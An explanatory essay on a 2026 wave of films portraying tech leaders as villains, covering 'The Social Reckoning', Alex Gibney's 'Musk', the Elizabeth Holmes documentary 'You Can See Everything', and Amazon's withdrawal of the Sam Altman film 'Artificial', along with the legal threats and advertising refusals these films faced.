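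The two Zuckerbergs are very different. "The Social Network" is built around two depositions, sworn interviews held by lawyers before a trial. Turner (2026) recalls in *Off the Mark* that Eisenberg's Zuckerberg glares across the table at the people suing him and makes clever remarks about how much smarter he is. He is unpleasant but often funnier than his accusers, and he has to answer them. Castillo thought the 2010 film tried to understand him, whereas Strong's version is relatively one-dimensional, too intent on success to risk it for anything else and almost comically uninterested in other people. Employees revere him and go through some pageantry to be in his awkward presence. Strong and White share no scenes, so the reporter who exposes this Zuckerberg never confronts him.

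This change probably makes the film a clearer accusation but a worse drama. Audiences could argue with Eisenberg's character, and some ended up admiring him. Strong's seems unlikely to win that kind of admiration.

### What Sorkin changed

When *The Social Network* came out, The Atlantic's *Truth and the Art of 'The Social Network'* quoted Sorkin as saying that he wanted his fidelity to be to storytelling and not to the truth. The official synopsis of *The Social Reckoning* calls it only "inspired by the true story". The real Horwitz discussed the film's accuracy in a Reuters article published on 5 October, which is Pandey's source for the altered chronology. Whitelaw (2026), in *Social Reckoning is media literacy with a $30m budget*, says Horwitz makes it very clear that the film is not entirely accurate.

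In the film's opening, for example, Haugen already works for Facebook when she sees on the site that her friend is in decline. The real Haugen also lost a friend to online extremism, but this happened before she joined the company. In 2021 she described a man who had helped her through an illness and then drifted into white nationalism on internet forums. Losing him was one of her reasons for asking to work on misinformation at Facebook. The change makes sense dramatically, and it also turns a general worry about the internet into evidence against one company.

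Other changes matter less and don't affect the central charge, which rests on public documents. Haugen has an engineering degree, but she worked as a product manager, not a data engineer. In the synopsis she enlists Horwitz's help, but in fact he was already writing to Facebook employees in search of sources and contacted her first.

### Reviews of "The Social Reckoning", and Meta's reply

Critics mostly disliked the film. Whitelaw, who writes a newsletter for people who moderate online content, cited reviews that called it "frustratingly flat" (Financial Times) and a "draggy, so-what journo drama" (IndieWire), and one in the Guardian that complained of false notes. The only entirely positive review Whitelaw had read was by someone who believed the film was completely accurate.

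Bui thought "The Social Reckoning" was neither novel nor very interestingly directed, and a drastic step down from "The Social Network". Barmann (2026), in *'The Social Reckoning' Is a Compelling Extended 'West Wing' Episode*, found it watchable but several years too late. Turner wanted more of the journalism that people enjoy in films like "All the President's Men", such as hunting for sources and poring over documents. Two critics were kinder. Zacharek (2026), in *Aaron Sorkin's The Social Reckoning Is a Brisk, Old-School Journalism Thriller*, called Sorkin's approach somewhat professorial but praised the pace and the acting. Bahr (2026), in *‘The Social Reckoning’ is classic Aaron Sorkin*, for the Associated Press, suggested forgetting "The Social Network" and taking the film as a typical Sorkin story about idealists, with the strengths and weaknesses that implies.

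Whitelaw didn't think the reviews mattered much. At a London press screening, leaflets on the seats urged people to "get angry". Whitelaw concluded that the film was meant to get the public to leave Meta, and that it was more $30 million worth of media literacy than a film. If so, the flat portrayal of Zuckerberg may be deliberate, since a campaign against Meta doesn't require a nuanced portrait of him.

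Meta has said nothing about the film that attracted much notice. It responded to the leak in 2021, when Zuckerberg told investors that he saw a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture". The company had a point about the Instagram slide. In the survey behind it, teenage girls with a given problem were more likely to think that Instagram helped than that it made things worse, for 11 of the 12 problems listed, all except body image. But Facebook could have published the rest of its research, and it published very little of it.

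The word "villain" fits Strong's Zuckerberg, because he makes choices that people suffer for and Sorkin doesn't excuse him. But he is less central to the film than Altman is to "Artificial", since most of the story is about Haugen and Horwitz. White, who played Horwitz, told Cremona that Facebook's "detailed knowledge" had shocked him most, because he had hoped to find more ignorance. The case against Zuckerberg rests entirely on that knowledge, so it doesn't depend on whether he is likeable.

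### How "Musk" makes its case

Alex Gibney's earlier documentaries covered the energy company Enron, the Church of Scientology and Elizabeth Holmes. He told the Associated Press that none of his other subjects had power on Musk's scale. In *Documentarian Alex Gibney on the power and influence of Elon Musk* (Bahr, 2026), an interview conducted just before the premiere, Gibney said he started out as a kind of admirer and took on the film after a friend persuaded him that it would be a portrait of power in this century.

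The Criterion Collection's *Alex Gibney’s Musk*, a survey of the history and reviews of Gibney's film about Musk, reports that by 2024 he had a fairly solid account of a businessman. Musk then became heavily involved in Trump's campaign. HBO, which was behind the project, encouraged Gibney to keep going, and the film grew from two hours to six before he cut it to about four.

The film's length is part of its argument. Croll (2026) wrote in *'Musk' Review*, for TheWrap, that if Gibney had stopped after 90 minutes, Musk's achievements would have seemed immortal, and that after three hours he would still have looked like a great man with flaws. The last hour undoes that impression. Mottram (2026) outlines the story in *Musk review*. It starts with a boy in Pretoria who loves science fiction and moves through his first internet company to SpaceX and Tesla, where Musk manoeuvres the co-founder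 Martin Eberhard off the board. Later come the $44 billion purchase of Twitter and the cost-cutting drive in Washington, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Gibney also covers Musk's reported drug use, his many children and deaths that people have blamed on self-driving Teslas.

NPR's *Elon Musk threatens to sue over Gibney documentary's "space lasers" claim* (2026) sums up Gibney's thesis that Musk is a "stock pumper" who became the richest man in the world by selling exaggerated promises to investors, the public and the government. Gibney told Bahr that Musk is an investor and not an inventor, and that his gift is for talking about the future so confidently that people give him money. In a profile that The Criterion Collection quotes, Steven Zeitchik concluded that such a man loses his power once people see through the sales pitch, but can do a lot of damage before they do.

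The thesis has a difficulty, which Gibney half concedes. Stock-pumping can't be the only source of Musk's power, because SpaceX's rockets reach orbit, Tesla has sold millions of cars, and governments depend on Musk's satellites because they work. Gibney told Bahr that the big difference between Musk and the people at Enron or Theranos was that Musk's companies employ a great many highly qualified engineers.

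### Politics, DOGE and AI

Gibney thinks Musk turned to Trump mostly for practical reasons, though many people explain the turn as a conversion, a reaction against what Musk calls the "woke mind virus". Musk follows federal money, Gibney told Bahr, and his companies faced many federal investigations, including a criminal one into Tesla. Gibney thought there was a good chance Musk would have gone to prison under a Kamala Harris administration, and pointed out that Musk had joked about it in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson.

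The investigations were real, but Gibney was guessing when he predicted prison, since prosecutors had not charged Musk with anything. A joke is also weak evidence of fear. The two explanations are compatible, because Musk could have feared prosecutors and also believed what he read online. In a review that The Criterion Collection quotes, Sam Adams of Slate wrote that the film shows Musk finding endless material on Twitter to confirm his biases, noticing that his most unrestrained posts got the biggest response, and giving his followers more of them.

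The most serious charge that any of these films could make concerns DOGE's dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Criterion Collection says it is widely believed that this has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths around the world, and even a small fraction of that number would outweigh anything Theranos did. Researchers reach such figures by modelling what happens when clinics and food programmes lose their funding, so the number is uncertain, and Musk has denied that the early cuts killed anyone.

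Judging by the reviews, AI has a small place in "Musk". OpenAI appears as one of several ventures that he helped to found and then left. Zeitchik thought the danger was Musk's control of enormous amounts of data, and the self-driving cars are a kind of AI product. Gibney's most noticeable use of AI is in the making of the film. Musk refused an interview, so Gibney's team compiled a database of everything he had said in public and had a computer-generated Musk sit in a chair and recite from it. Mottram thought this didn't quite work and asked why Gibney hadn't simply played the recordings. Leonardo Goi, another critic quoted by The Criterion Collection, found a fake Musk appropriate for a man with a fake persona. A computer-generated Musk is an odd choice for a film about a man who misleads people, although the words are authentic.

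### The witnesses and the lasers

Gibney's interviewees include Musk's first wife, Justine; his father, Errol; a co-founder of Tesla; former business partners; and several journalists. Many others refused to take part. Gibney told Bahr that people inside Musk's companies, and even his admirers, were terrified of speaking on camera, and that some said they would need Musk's permission. This fear supports Gibney's argument about power, but it also skews his evidence. Goi described the people who did talk as reformed disciples and longtime sceptics. Mottram noticed that Gibney hardly reached out to Musk's devotees, and called the film "a little one-sided" but far from a hatchet job.

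The most disputed witness is Ashley St. Clair, a former pro-Trump influencer who has a child with Musk. According to The Contrarian, she says she declined to sign a confidentiality agreement worth $40 million. In the film she describes text messages from Musk, which NPR obtained and authenticated. On 6 October 2024 he wrote that he was feeling more optimistic about a Trump victory because "tomorrow we unleash the anomaly in the matrix". When she asked what he meant, he mentioned lasers from space and said he had more than ten thousand of them. When Gibney asks whether this referred to SpaceX's satellites, she replies that she doesn't know where else he has lasers.

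*Elon Musk Threatens Legal Action Over Alex Gibney Documentary* (Chitwood, 2026) describes the film as alleging that Musk interfered in the election. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, interpreted the exchange the same way. In a letter to Gibney's production company, he connected it to a debunked theory that SpaceX's Starlink satellites had uploaded votes for Trump in swing states. Spiro wrote that election officials and independent security researchers had refuted the theory in November 2024, and that Starlink satellites use lasers only to communicate with one another.

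Spiro's argument is more convincing. SpaceX had said earlier in 2024 that its satellites carried about 9,000 lasers, so the number in the text is an ordinary fact about Starlink. The date also fits badly with vote-rigging, because "tomorrow" was four weeks before election day. The messages are strange, and they show that Musk expected to help Trump with something. But he helped Trump openly by spending more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the election, which is a far better example of unchecked power than the lasers.

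An insinuation can be weak and still fall far short of defamation. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told NPR that Musk would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Gibney knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. She thought Musk disliked the film and wanted to intimidate its distributors.

### Musk's reaction, and the film's critics

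Musk responded on X before he or Spiro had seen the film, calling it a "hit piece" and accusing Gibney of "fabricating a false film". Gibney asked him how he would know. The A.V. Club's *No one put in the newspaper that Elon is mad* reports that Musk also said the film was worse than dog excrement and shared pictures of Gibney with excrement on his head. Spiro's complaint was more serious: he said the production had refused to hear from Musk's side. Gibney says he asked Musk for an interview and Musk declined.

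Most reviews were admiring, though few critics found much new in the film. Mottram doubted that it contained any revelations. Beatrice Loayza of the New York Times, quoted by The Criterion Collection, agreed that most of it wasn't particularly new but felt "a fearsome power" in seeing it all together. Several critics singled out St. Clair's line near the end, "Elon is a nuke." As the film reached cinemas nationwide, Zeitchik noted news reports that SpaceX appeared to have limited a satellite service in a way that made it harder for Ukraine to fend off Russian attacks. Gibney had been warning about this kind of private foreign policy.

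The Italian newspaper il Giornale disagreed completely. Its article *Il film contro Musk sbaglia mira e lo trasforma in eroe* (2026) ("The film against Musk misses its target and turns him into a hero") called "Musk" a political operation whose four hours of accusations fail to discredit the businessman. This may be partly right, since a viewer who already likes Musk could come away impressed by how much he has done and how many enemies he has made by doing it.

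Musk fits the definition of a villain at least as well as Altman does. He is at the centre of the film throughout, and Gibney blames him for harm on a very large scale. Gibney explains Musk's behaviour, without excusing it, as noble cause corruption, in which somebody who believes he is saving the planet or taking humanity to Mars comes to think that anything he does for the cause is justified. According to Movieplayer.it's *Alex Gibney rilegge Elon* (2026), Gibney also said in Venice that everyone is involved, because we allowed Musk and the other technology oligarchs to accumulate so much power.

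### Thirty-four days with Elizabeth Holmes

Gibney told Bahr that Musk, like Holmes, bent the truth to serve his impulses. Gibney's 2019 film about Holmes, "The Inventor", told the Theranos story in the usual way, with documents and former employees, while "You Can See Everything" hardly uses either.

In *You Can See Everything*, Nathan Fielder moves in with Elizabeth Holmes 34 days before she begins an 11-year sentence, while she is living in a San Diego beach house with her partner, Billy Evans, and their two small children (Crow, *You Can See Everything Review*, 2026). Fielder is a comedian whose series "The Rehearsal" helps people prepare for difficult moments by staging them with actors in exact replicas of the places involved. His co-director, Lance Oppenheim, makes documentaries about real people who seem invented. According to The A.V. Club's *Nathan Fielder's Elizabeth Holmes doc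 You Can See Everything* (2026), Oppenheim follows Fielder while Fielder covers Holmes, so the audience watches Fielder as much as Holmes.

Some of what they film is plainly a performance for the cameras, such as quiet moments between the couple. Other scenes are much harder to read. A crew scans Holmes's face and body to make a hologram, which will stand in the house so that her children can grow up with some idea of their mother. Evans talks about reworking the Edison, the Theranos machine that couldn't do what the company promised, into something that would work, and the phrase "Theranos 2.0" comes up. (In 2025, when reporters found out about a diagnostics start-up that Evans was running, the company publicly denied being Theranos 2.0.)

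Fielder also uses re-enactment. Jacobin's *Nathan Fielder Enters Silicon Valley’s Vortex of Delusion* (2026) describes him meticulously restaging small events and attaching enormous significance to a gesture or a word. His lack of politeness makes him a useful interviewer. Evans met Holmes in 2017, when Theranos was collapsing and under investigation. In Crow's account, Fielder asks Evans whether he saw all that and decided he wanted it to be his life.

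In their strangest exchange, Holmes says she has never heard of Abbott and Costello or their sketch "Who's on First?", about a baseball player named Who. Fielder makes her watch the sketch on his laptop. She acts amused but can't explain the joke, and Evans takes this as proof that she understands the world differently from other people. Jacobin's critic, Jeff Fuller, saw this argument leading to the suggestion that what an ordinary juror calls lying may be something else in her case.

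### Does the film condemn her?

Holmes tells Fielder that she has never lied about Theranos or anything else. When pressed, she says she might once have pretended to be ill to get out of a party, but she can't remember doing it. Hardly anyone could truthfully claim never to have lied, and the claim probably damages her more than a cross-examination would.

Fuller, though, found the film's interrogation of the facts "minimal" and recommended court transcripts or John Carreyrou's book "Bad Blood" to anyone who wants the facts. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. The same jury acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients, although Theranos had sent many of them unreliable results. A more conventional film would have had to address both the convictions and the acquittals.

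Holmes and Evans presented the project as "radical transparency". Fuller suspected an attempt to launder Holmes's reputation, and Crow thought the couple plainly wanted a sympathetic puff piece. Critics disagree about how close the film comes to being one. Marsh (2026), in *You Can See Everything Is Unexpectedly Heartbreaking*, for the New Republic, thought it emphasized Holmes's humanity without excusing the fraud. Spilde (2026), in *"You Can See Everything" and the tragedy of Elizabeth Holmes*, read it as a tragedy that mixes fact and fiction to reach sad truths. The Ringer's *‘You Can See Everything’ Through Nathan Fielder’s Looking Glass* (2026) leaves open whether even the title is an accusation or an absolution, and suggests it may have five or six meanings.

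Fuller's reaction may be the best test. He watched Fielder become gradually more willing to believe Holmes, didn't believe that Fielder really believed her, and enjoyed imagining for three hours that there might be more to her. He left still thinking that she was guilty of everything she was in prison for and a great deal besides. The film evidently let him feel sympathy without changing his verdict. Other people may react differently, particularly those too young to remember Theranos, because the film leaves out so much of the evidence.

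The film humanises Holmes more directly than it condemns her. It shows her with a baby a few weeks before she has to leave it. It condemns her mostly by letting her talk, and because she denies everything throughout, it depends on audiences already knowing that the machine didn't work. Crow thought of the film as a cat-and-mouse game between two master manipulators, which is different from a hero confronting a villain. Holmes is the only convicted criminal among the four central figures in the wave, yet "villain" applies least comfortably to her. She has made no widely noticed public reply to the finished film.

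### Indifference, power and deception

Sorkin accuses Zuckerberg of indifference to harm he knew about. Proving this requires documents that show what he or his managers knew, which Haugen supplied, but not evidence that he lied or wanted anyone to suffer. His best defences are that the harm was smaller than his critics believe, and that stopping it would have meant deciding what billions of people may say. Sorkin lets his Zuckerberg make a version of the second argument, though not very well.

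Gibney's main objection to Musk is that nobody can stop him, which would still partly hold if Musk used his power kindly. This kind of blame needs the least investigation, because Musk's campaign spending and job in Washington were public. It is also harder to convince an audience of, because people who approve of what Musk did may not mind that one man was able to do it.

Holmes is accused of deception, which is easy to understand. The question is whether she was deluded and sincerely thought the machine would eventually work, or was a fraud who knew it didn't. The jury decided that she had knowingly deceived investors. Fielder reopens the question by living with someone who may be unable to tell delusion from fraud.

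The three accusations overlap, but American law handles deception best. Haugen's lawyers took her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, and argued that Facebook had misled its shareholders about the harm it was doing. Prosecutors reportedly examined whether Tesla had misled investors and customers about self-driving. Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors, not for what Theranos told patients. The Altman of "Artificial" is also a deceiver, but his accusers in 2023 were board members of a charity, and his investors wanted him back.

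## Did technology companies' money or pressure affect the films' release?

Amazon paid for "Artificial", and before Luca Guadagnino had finished it, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Less than four months later, Amazon gave up the film. The investment is the most likely reason, but nobody has published proof. The pressure on the film "Musk" was easier to see because some of it came from Elon Musk's lawyer and the social network Musk controls.

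### How Amazon gave up "Artificial"

Executives at Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film company, knew early what kind of film they were funding. They saw every early version of Simon Rich's script before Guadagnino joined, according to a report in the trade magazine Variety quoted in Siegler's *Amazon Meddles*. Filming ran from the end of July to October 2025, and the film cost about $40 million. Amazon was then the big backer of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, and had only loose ties with OpenAI. Those ties grew closer in November, when OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud computing from Amazon.

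On 27 February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion later if certain conditions were met (The Washington Times, 2026). OpenAI would also use more of Amazon's cloud services. Many articles about the film say that Amazon had already invested the full $50 billion. In June, Amazon had probably not yet paid most of that money, so the companies still had much of the deal to complete.

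TheWrap reported that Amazon was planning to release "Artificial" in early 2027, perhaps after a premiere at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. But on 19 June the newsletter Puck reported that Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM, had told Guadagnino and the producers that the studio would not release it. Amazon confirmed this the same day, praised Guadagnino, said that "Artificial" would be "better served if it were released by a different studio", and promised to help find one. Rival studios had watched the film the day before.

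Guadagnino's agency, CAA, showed the film to more buyers over the weekend. Focus Features, Netflix, A24 and Clockwork, a division of Warner Bros., all turned it down, according to ComingSoon's *Netflix, A24 Pass on Andrew Garfield’s Sam Altman Movie After Amazon*, which cites Variety. Mubi, a distributor that had worked with Guadagnino before, then looked like the favourite, but on 30 June Neon (2026) announced that it had bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM. Neon told the Associated Press that it had bought the film after a bidding process and would enter it in that season's Oscar race, as Coyle (2026) reported in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*. Neon later chose to open the film on Christmas Day, a date it had been holding for another film, "A Place in Hell".

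Neon wouldn't say what it had paid, and the two leaked accounts differ widely. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino’s AI-Themed “Artificial”* relayed a report that Neon had offered more than $20 million, its highest price ever, while Mubi had lowered its bid once other studios passed. A week later, Dark Horizons' *More Details On NEON’s “Artificial” Deal* cited the gossip column Page Six, which said that Neon had paid nothing up front. The first deal would have repaid about half of Amazon's costs immediately, while the second would leave Amazon relying on a share of later income, if it had negotiated one. Both accounts could be partly true if the $20 million was mostly a promise to spend on marketing, though this is a guess.

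A source told the New York Times that Guadagnino was "shocked" by Amazon's decision, although a headline in The People's Movies described him as "unsurprised". In his first public comment, a week after the news, he told an Italian interviewer that he couldn't say much while the matter was unresolved. TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie ‘Artificial’* translates him as also saying that the film is about a small technology oligarchy that exercises "truly radical control" and is changing the identity of whole countries.

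### Why did Amazon do it?

Amazon has never given a reason for dropping the film, and the only explanation offered privately on its behalf doesn't quite fit its public denial. A source familiar with the company's thinking told Puck that the finished film was markedly darker than Rich's script and Guadagnino's pitch, and that Hopkins dropped it after watching a cut. But TheWrap reported that the studio denied that the subject matter or tone had anything to do with the decision.

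"Artificial" may well have got darker, but there could still be a conflict of interest, because a dark film about Altman is a bigger problem for a company that has just invested in his business.

Public announcements establish the date and size of the investment, but the claim that it caused Amazon to drop the film rests on timing and outsiders' opinions. In TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, an unnamed "top agent" calls it "undoubtable" that the investment influenced the decision, but doesn't say how they know. TheWrap also asked ChatGPT, and its answer also suggested a conflict of interest, presumably because it relied on the same news stories. OpenAI didn't respond to TheWrap's questions. Variety pointed out that Altman attended Jeff Bezos's wedding in 2025, but Welch quotes Altman as saying that the two never spoke about Amazon's decision. Even The Playlist's *‘Artificial’: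 Amazon Dumps Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie*, which calls Amazon's statement cowardly, concedes that the timing doesn't prove Altman or OpenAI pressured Amazon.

Hopkins may not have needed a phone call from anyone to see Amazon's financial interest. Siegler compared a deal worth $50 billion with a film he put at $50 million, a thousandth as much. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make Amazon's stake far more valuable.

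Dropping the film did not help OpenAI. Amazon would have released it in early 2027, whereas Neon is releasing it in December 2026, after months of publicity about Amazon's withdrawal. The sale makes more sense if Amazon mainly wanted to keep its own name off an attack on a business partner than if it wanted to protect Altman's reputation. A studio that wants to suppress a film can keep it unreleased, as Warner Bros. did with the nearly finished "Batgirl" in 2022.

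There is little evidence that Amazon thought "Artificial" was bad. One agent who had read the script told TheWrap that it was "a big 'who cares' slog". Variety heard that test screenings had gone very well, but it reported this just as CAA was looking for a buyer, so its sources may have wanted to help sell the film. The mostly good reviews in October also make it less likely that Amazon thought the film was bad, though Hopkins made his decision months earlier and may have seen a different cut.

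It is easier to believe that Amazon dropped the film because it doubted the film would make money. Four buyers turned it down within days. Amazon MGM had just had three expensive flops, "Mercy", "Crime 101" and "Masters of the Universe", and Guadagnino's last film for the studio, "After the Hunt", had also failed in cinemas. "The Social Reckoning" was going to reach much the same audience first. Marketing a film nationwide can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a studio can save money by dropping a film it has already paid to make. But Amazon could have put "Artificial" on its own streaming service, Prime Video, with hardly any marketing, as studios often do with films they have lost faith in, and it gave up that option too. It had also spent $75 million on a documentary about Melania Trump, so it doesn't judge every film by likely ticket sales.

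Legal risk is the least supported explanation. Nobody has reported a threat from Altman or OpenAI over the film, and a much smaller company was willing to release it. Siegler speculated that Altman may have feared the film would provoke more threats against him or his family.

A conflict of interest fits the facts best because it can explain why Amazon didn't even want the film for Prime Video. It probably wasn't the only reason, and it is a weaker explanation for why other buyers passed. The Playlist's *‘Artificial’: MUBI & NEON Circling OpenAI Biopic From Luca Guadagnino* noted that A24 attracted some suspicion because of its connection to OpenAI. Josh Kushner's investment firm has put money into both companies. The other three buyers may simply have doubted that a $40 million dialogue-heavy drama would make money.

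### The legal threats against "Musk"

Bleecker Street, a small independent distributor, had the rights to release "Musk" in American cinemas, and the film was to go to HBO Max afterwards, Screen Daily reported. Universal had the rights to cinemas overseas. Finding distributors may have taken a while. In August 2025, World of Reel's *‘Musk’: Alex Gibney’s Elon Musk Doc Heads to Theaters* claimed, without naming a source, that one distributor after another had passed on the film.

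Before anyone had seen the film, legal experts worried that rich subjects who fight back could scare companies away from projects like it, according to *The Musk Documentary Minefield* (Lowry, 2026). That same week in June, Musk threatened to sue Congressman Ro Khanna for saying that the USAID cuts would cause millions of deaths.

The letter from Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, reached Gibney's production company, Jigsaw, within two days of the Venice premiere. It concerned the text messages about lasers in space and the debunked theory that Starlink satellites had changed votes. NPR reported that Spiro told the filmmakers they were "on notice, before release", that the insinuation was false. The notice serves a legal purpose, because Musk would have to prove actual malice to win a defamation case, and a company that releases a film after receiving a detailed rebuttal will find it harder to plead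 ignorance. Spiro also wrote that "defamation does not require an express accusation", according to The A.V. Club's *"Free speech absolutist" Elon Musk threatens legal action over unflattering documentary*. He needed that argument because nobody in the exchange about the lasers says that Musk changed any votes.

Jigsaw answered that the First Amendment protects its right to examine powerful public figures, and noted that Musk has called himself a "free speech absolutist". Ashley St. Clair, whose messages had caused the dispute, told NPR that Musk's side was "more likely to colonize Mars" than to win a case against Gibney. Bleecker Street didn't back down either, and on 14 September it brought the American opening forward by a week (Fuster, 2026, *'Musk' Documentary Moves Release Date Up a Week Amid Rave Reviews*).

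### Did Universal waver?

Universal seems to have been more nervous. On 17 September the Hollywood Reporter wrote that the studio was backing away from releasing the film outside North America. (The A.V. Club's *That Musk documentary might be at risk* said that the American release was in doubt, but Universal didn't control that.) The same day, *Universal Remains Committed to Releasing 'Musk' Documentary* (Gonzalez, 2026) quoted an unnamed insider as saying that the plans "have not changed" and reported that the studio was still working out its international strategy, according to the insider. The insider said "we", so this was presumably Universal's position, but the anonymity suggests that the studio may not have been fully committed.

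By 6 October Siegler considered the rumours "seemingly unfounded", or at least out of date. Five days later Lindsay (2026), in *'Musk' Director Alex Gibney Says Universal Wavered on Global Rollout*, reported that Gibney had told the New York Times, on the record, that Universal had hesitated. Gibney answered "Maybe" when asked whether the studio had worried about releasing a film about the world's richest man in the current political environment.

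Gibney had a film to promote, but he was also dealing with Universal and gave his name, so his account is more credible than the anonymous denial. He doesn't claim to know the motive. Spiro's letter could have made Universal hesitate, and so could a running time of nearly four hours. Politics may also have mattered, because Universal's parent company, Comcast, owns the television network NBC, whose stations need federal licences, and Musk and Trump had made up after their 2025 quarrel. No one at Comcast has confirmed any of these explanations.

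### The rejected advertisements

In September Bleecker Street tried to buy advertisements for the Musk documentary's trailer on the main social networks, and all of them refused. The Hollywood Reporter broke the story on 25 September, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 relayed the details in *马斯克纪录片预告片遭YouTube、TikTok和Meta拒绝投放广告* (2026) ("YouTube, TikTok and Meta refuse to run ads for Musk documentary trailer"). YouTube, TikTok and Meta cited political content. The trailer shows a political rally from 2024 and mentions that year's election at the end, but it doesn't ask viewers to vote for anyone. TikTok and Meta have long restricted political advertising. YouTube's refusal was more puzzling because YouTube accepts campaign advertisements from verified candidates.

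Two of the companies, Meta and YouTube, lifted their restrictions on ads for the *Musk* documentary within a day. "This was an error and we're restoring the ads," a Meta spokesperson told Murphy (*YouTube, Meta Restore Ads for 'Musk' Documentary*, 2026). YouTube pointed out that the trailer had always been available on its site as an ordinary video.

Meta could plausibly have rejected the trailer by mistake. The platforms rely heavily on software to sort advertisements, and a trailer that shows a campaign rally resembles a political advertisement. Meta also has no obvious reason to protect Musk, who owns a rival network. But Meta upheld the refusal when Bleecker Street appealed, and identified the error only after a major trade publication had written about the refusal.

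TikTok went further and permanently suspended the film's account on Friday 16 October, as the film was opening nationwide, again citing political content. Bleecker Street appealed. Anastasakos (2026), in *Explosive Elon Musk Film Hit With Shocking Censorship*, notes that Larry Ellison, an ally of Musk and co-founder of the software company Oracle, is one of TikTok's owners. This understandably makes people suspicious, but there is no evidence that Ellison was involved in the suspension.

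The clearest case of pressure came from X. According to the Hollywood Reporter's account, as relayed by 凤凰网, X refused advertisements for "Musk" without discussing them, then refused advertisements for Bleecker Street's other upcoming films. A filter for political content might catch the "Musk" trailer, but it wouldn't catch the distributor's unrelated films, so this looks like retaliation by a company that Musk controls. X is probably within its rights, since a private company can turn away most advertisers. The refusals still hurt a small distributor, because documentaries have little money for marketing and depend on social media and word of mouth. They also brought "Musk" some free publicity and gave Gibney another example of the power he was complaining about.

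### The films that stalled and the four that didn't

Some films about technology leaders have stalled at a much earlier stage. In 2023 A24 bought the rights to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk for Darren Aronofsky to direct, but no film has appeared. Others have tried for years to make a film about Peter Thiel, the investor who secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker. No cause is publicly known in either case. Both men are rich and willing to go to court, but Hollywood announces many more films than it makes, so two stalled projects are weak evidence of pressure.

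Pressure would be hardest to detect at the script stage. Amazon's withdrawal became news because the film was nearly finished and had famous people in it. If a studio turns down a script because of a cloud contract, the writer may never find out why. A top manager told TheWrap that Amazon's decision would make people "think twice" about bringing projects to the company, and the effects could take years to show.

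Still, every film in the wave found a distributor, and in October Pandey listed four from the same season. Three of the distributors, Neon, A24 and Bleecker Street, are independent and have less to lose than Amazon or Comcast from offending a technology leader. A24 had turned down the film about Altman but released the one about Holmes, who no longer has a company or much money. The fourth, Sony Pictures, belongs to a large electronics group with many other business interests. It opened "The Social Reckoning" on schedule, with no reported interference from Meta.

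## Is the tech CEO as villain new?

Hollywood was using technology bosses as villains long before 2026 and had been dramatizing the lives of real founders since at least 1999, but it rarely made real founders the villains. Before the autumn 2026 films, filmmakers mostly saved their harshest treatment for fictional founders or for real ones who had already lost their companies.

| Title | Founder | Position when it came out | Portrayal |
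|---|---|---|---|
| "Pirates of Silicon Valley" (1999, television film) | Steve Jobs and Bill Gates | Running Apple and Microsoft | Flawed geniuses |
| "The Social Network" (2010) | Mark Zuckerberg | Running Facebook | Flawed genius, close to a villain |
| "Jobs" (2013) | Steve Jobs | Died in 2011 | Hero with faults |
| "Ex Machina" (2014) | Invented head of a search company | – | Villain |
| "Steve Jobs" (2015) | Steve Jobs | Died in 2011 | Flawed genius |
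| "Super Pumped" (2022, series) | Travis Kalanick of Uber | Resigned in 2017 | Villain |
| "The Dropout" (2022, series) | Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos | Awaiting sentence | Villain, with some sympathy |
| "WeCrashed" (2022, series) | Adam Neumann of WeWork | Resigned in 2019 | Comic villain |
| "Glass Onion" (2022) | Invented technology billionaire | – | Villain and fool |
| "Mountainhead" (2025, television film) | Four invented technology moguls | – | Villains and fools |

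### Real founders and invented ones

"Pirates of Silicon Valley" is about the rivalry between Jobs (Noah Wyle) and Gates (Anthony Michael Hall). The film's Jobs bullies his staff and denies that his daughter is his, and its Gates gets rich partly by copying Apple, so Monica Castillo is being generous when she remembers both characters in The A.V. Club as benevolent agents of change. The real Jobs probably didn't mind the film much, because he invited Wyle to impersonate him on stage at a Macintosh trade show the summer it came out.

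"Jobs", with Ashton Kutcher, includes some of the same bad behaviour but opens with its hero unveiling the iPod to applause. "Steve Jobs", written by Aaron Sorkin and directed by Danny Boyle, is harder to classify. Castillo calls it breathless, but Coyle (2023), in *Tech bros are Hollywood's latest super villains*, an Associated Press feature that Fortune also carried, calls it critical and lists it alongside films with outright villains. Ynetnews' *Zuckerberg was first* (2025) describes the film's Jobs as a jerk who betrays his friends but is truly inspiring. An essay in The Drift explains that he can be both because his vanity and bullying come across as part of a mission to improve the world, and make the mission more impressive. "Flawed genius" here means roughly that the film shows real faults but treats them as a necessary part of the character's talent.

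Fictional founders seldom get this excuse. In "Ex Machina", a search-engine billionaire (Oscar Isaac) secretly builds robots with human-like minds and keeps them locked in his house until two of them kill him. His brilliance doesn't excuse him in the film. Of the earlier films in the table, "Ex Machina" is the closest in subject to "Artificial".

In "Glass Onion", a murder mystery by Rian Johnson, Edward Norton's Miles Bron isn't even brilliant. The detective works out that he is an idiot who has got by on lies and made-up words. "Mountainhead", by Jesse Armstrong, the creator of "Succession", has three billionaires spending a weekend at the mansion of a friend, whom they mock for being worth only about half a billion dollars. Meanwhile, fake videos made with one man's AI tools set off massacres around the world. Three of the four men decide to murder the other. (The host is Jason Schwartzman,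 who gives one of the warnings in "Artificial".)

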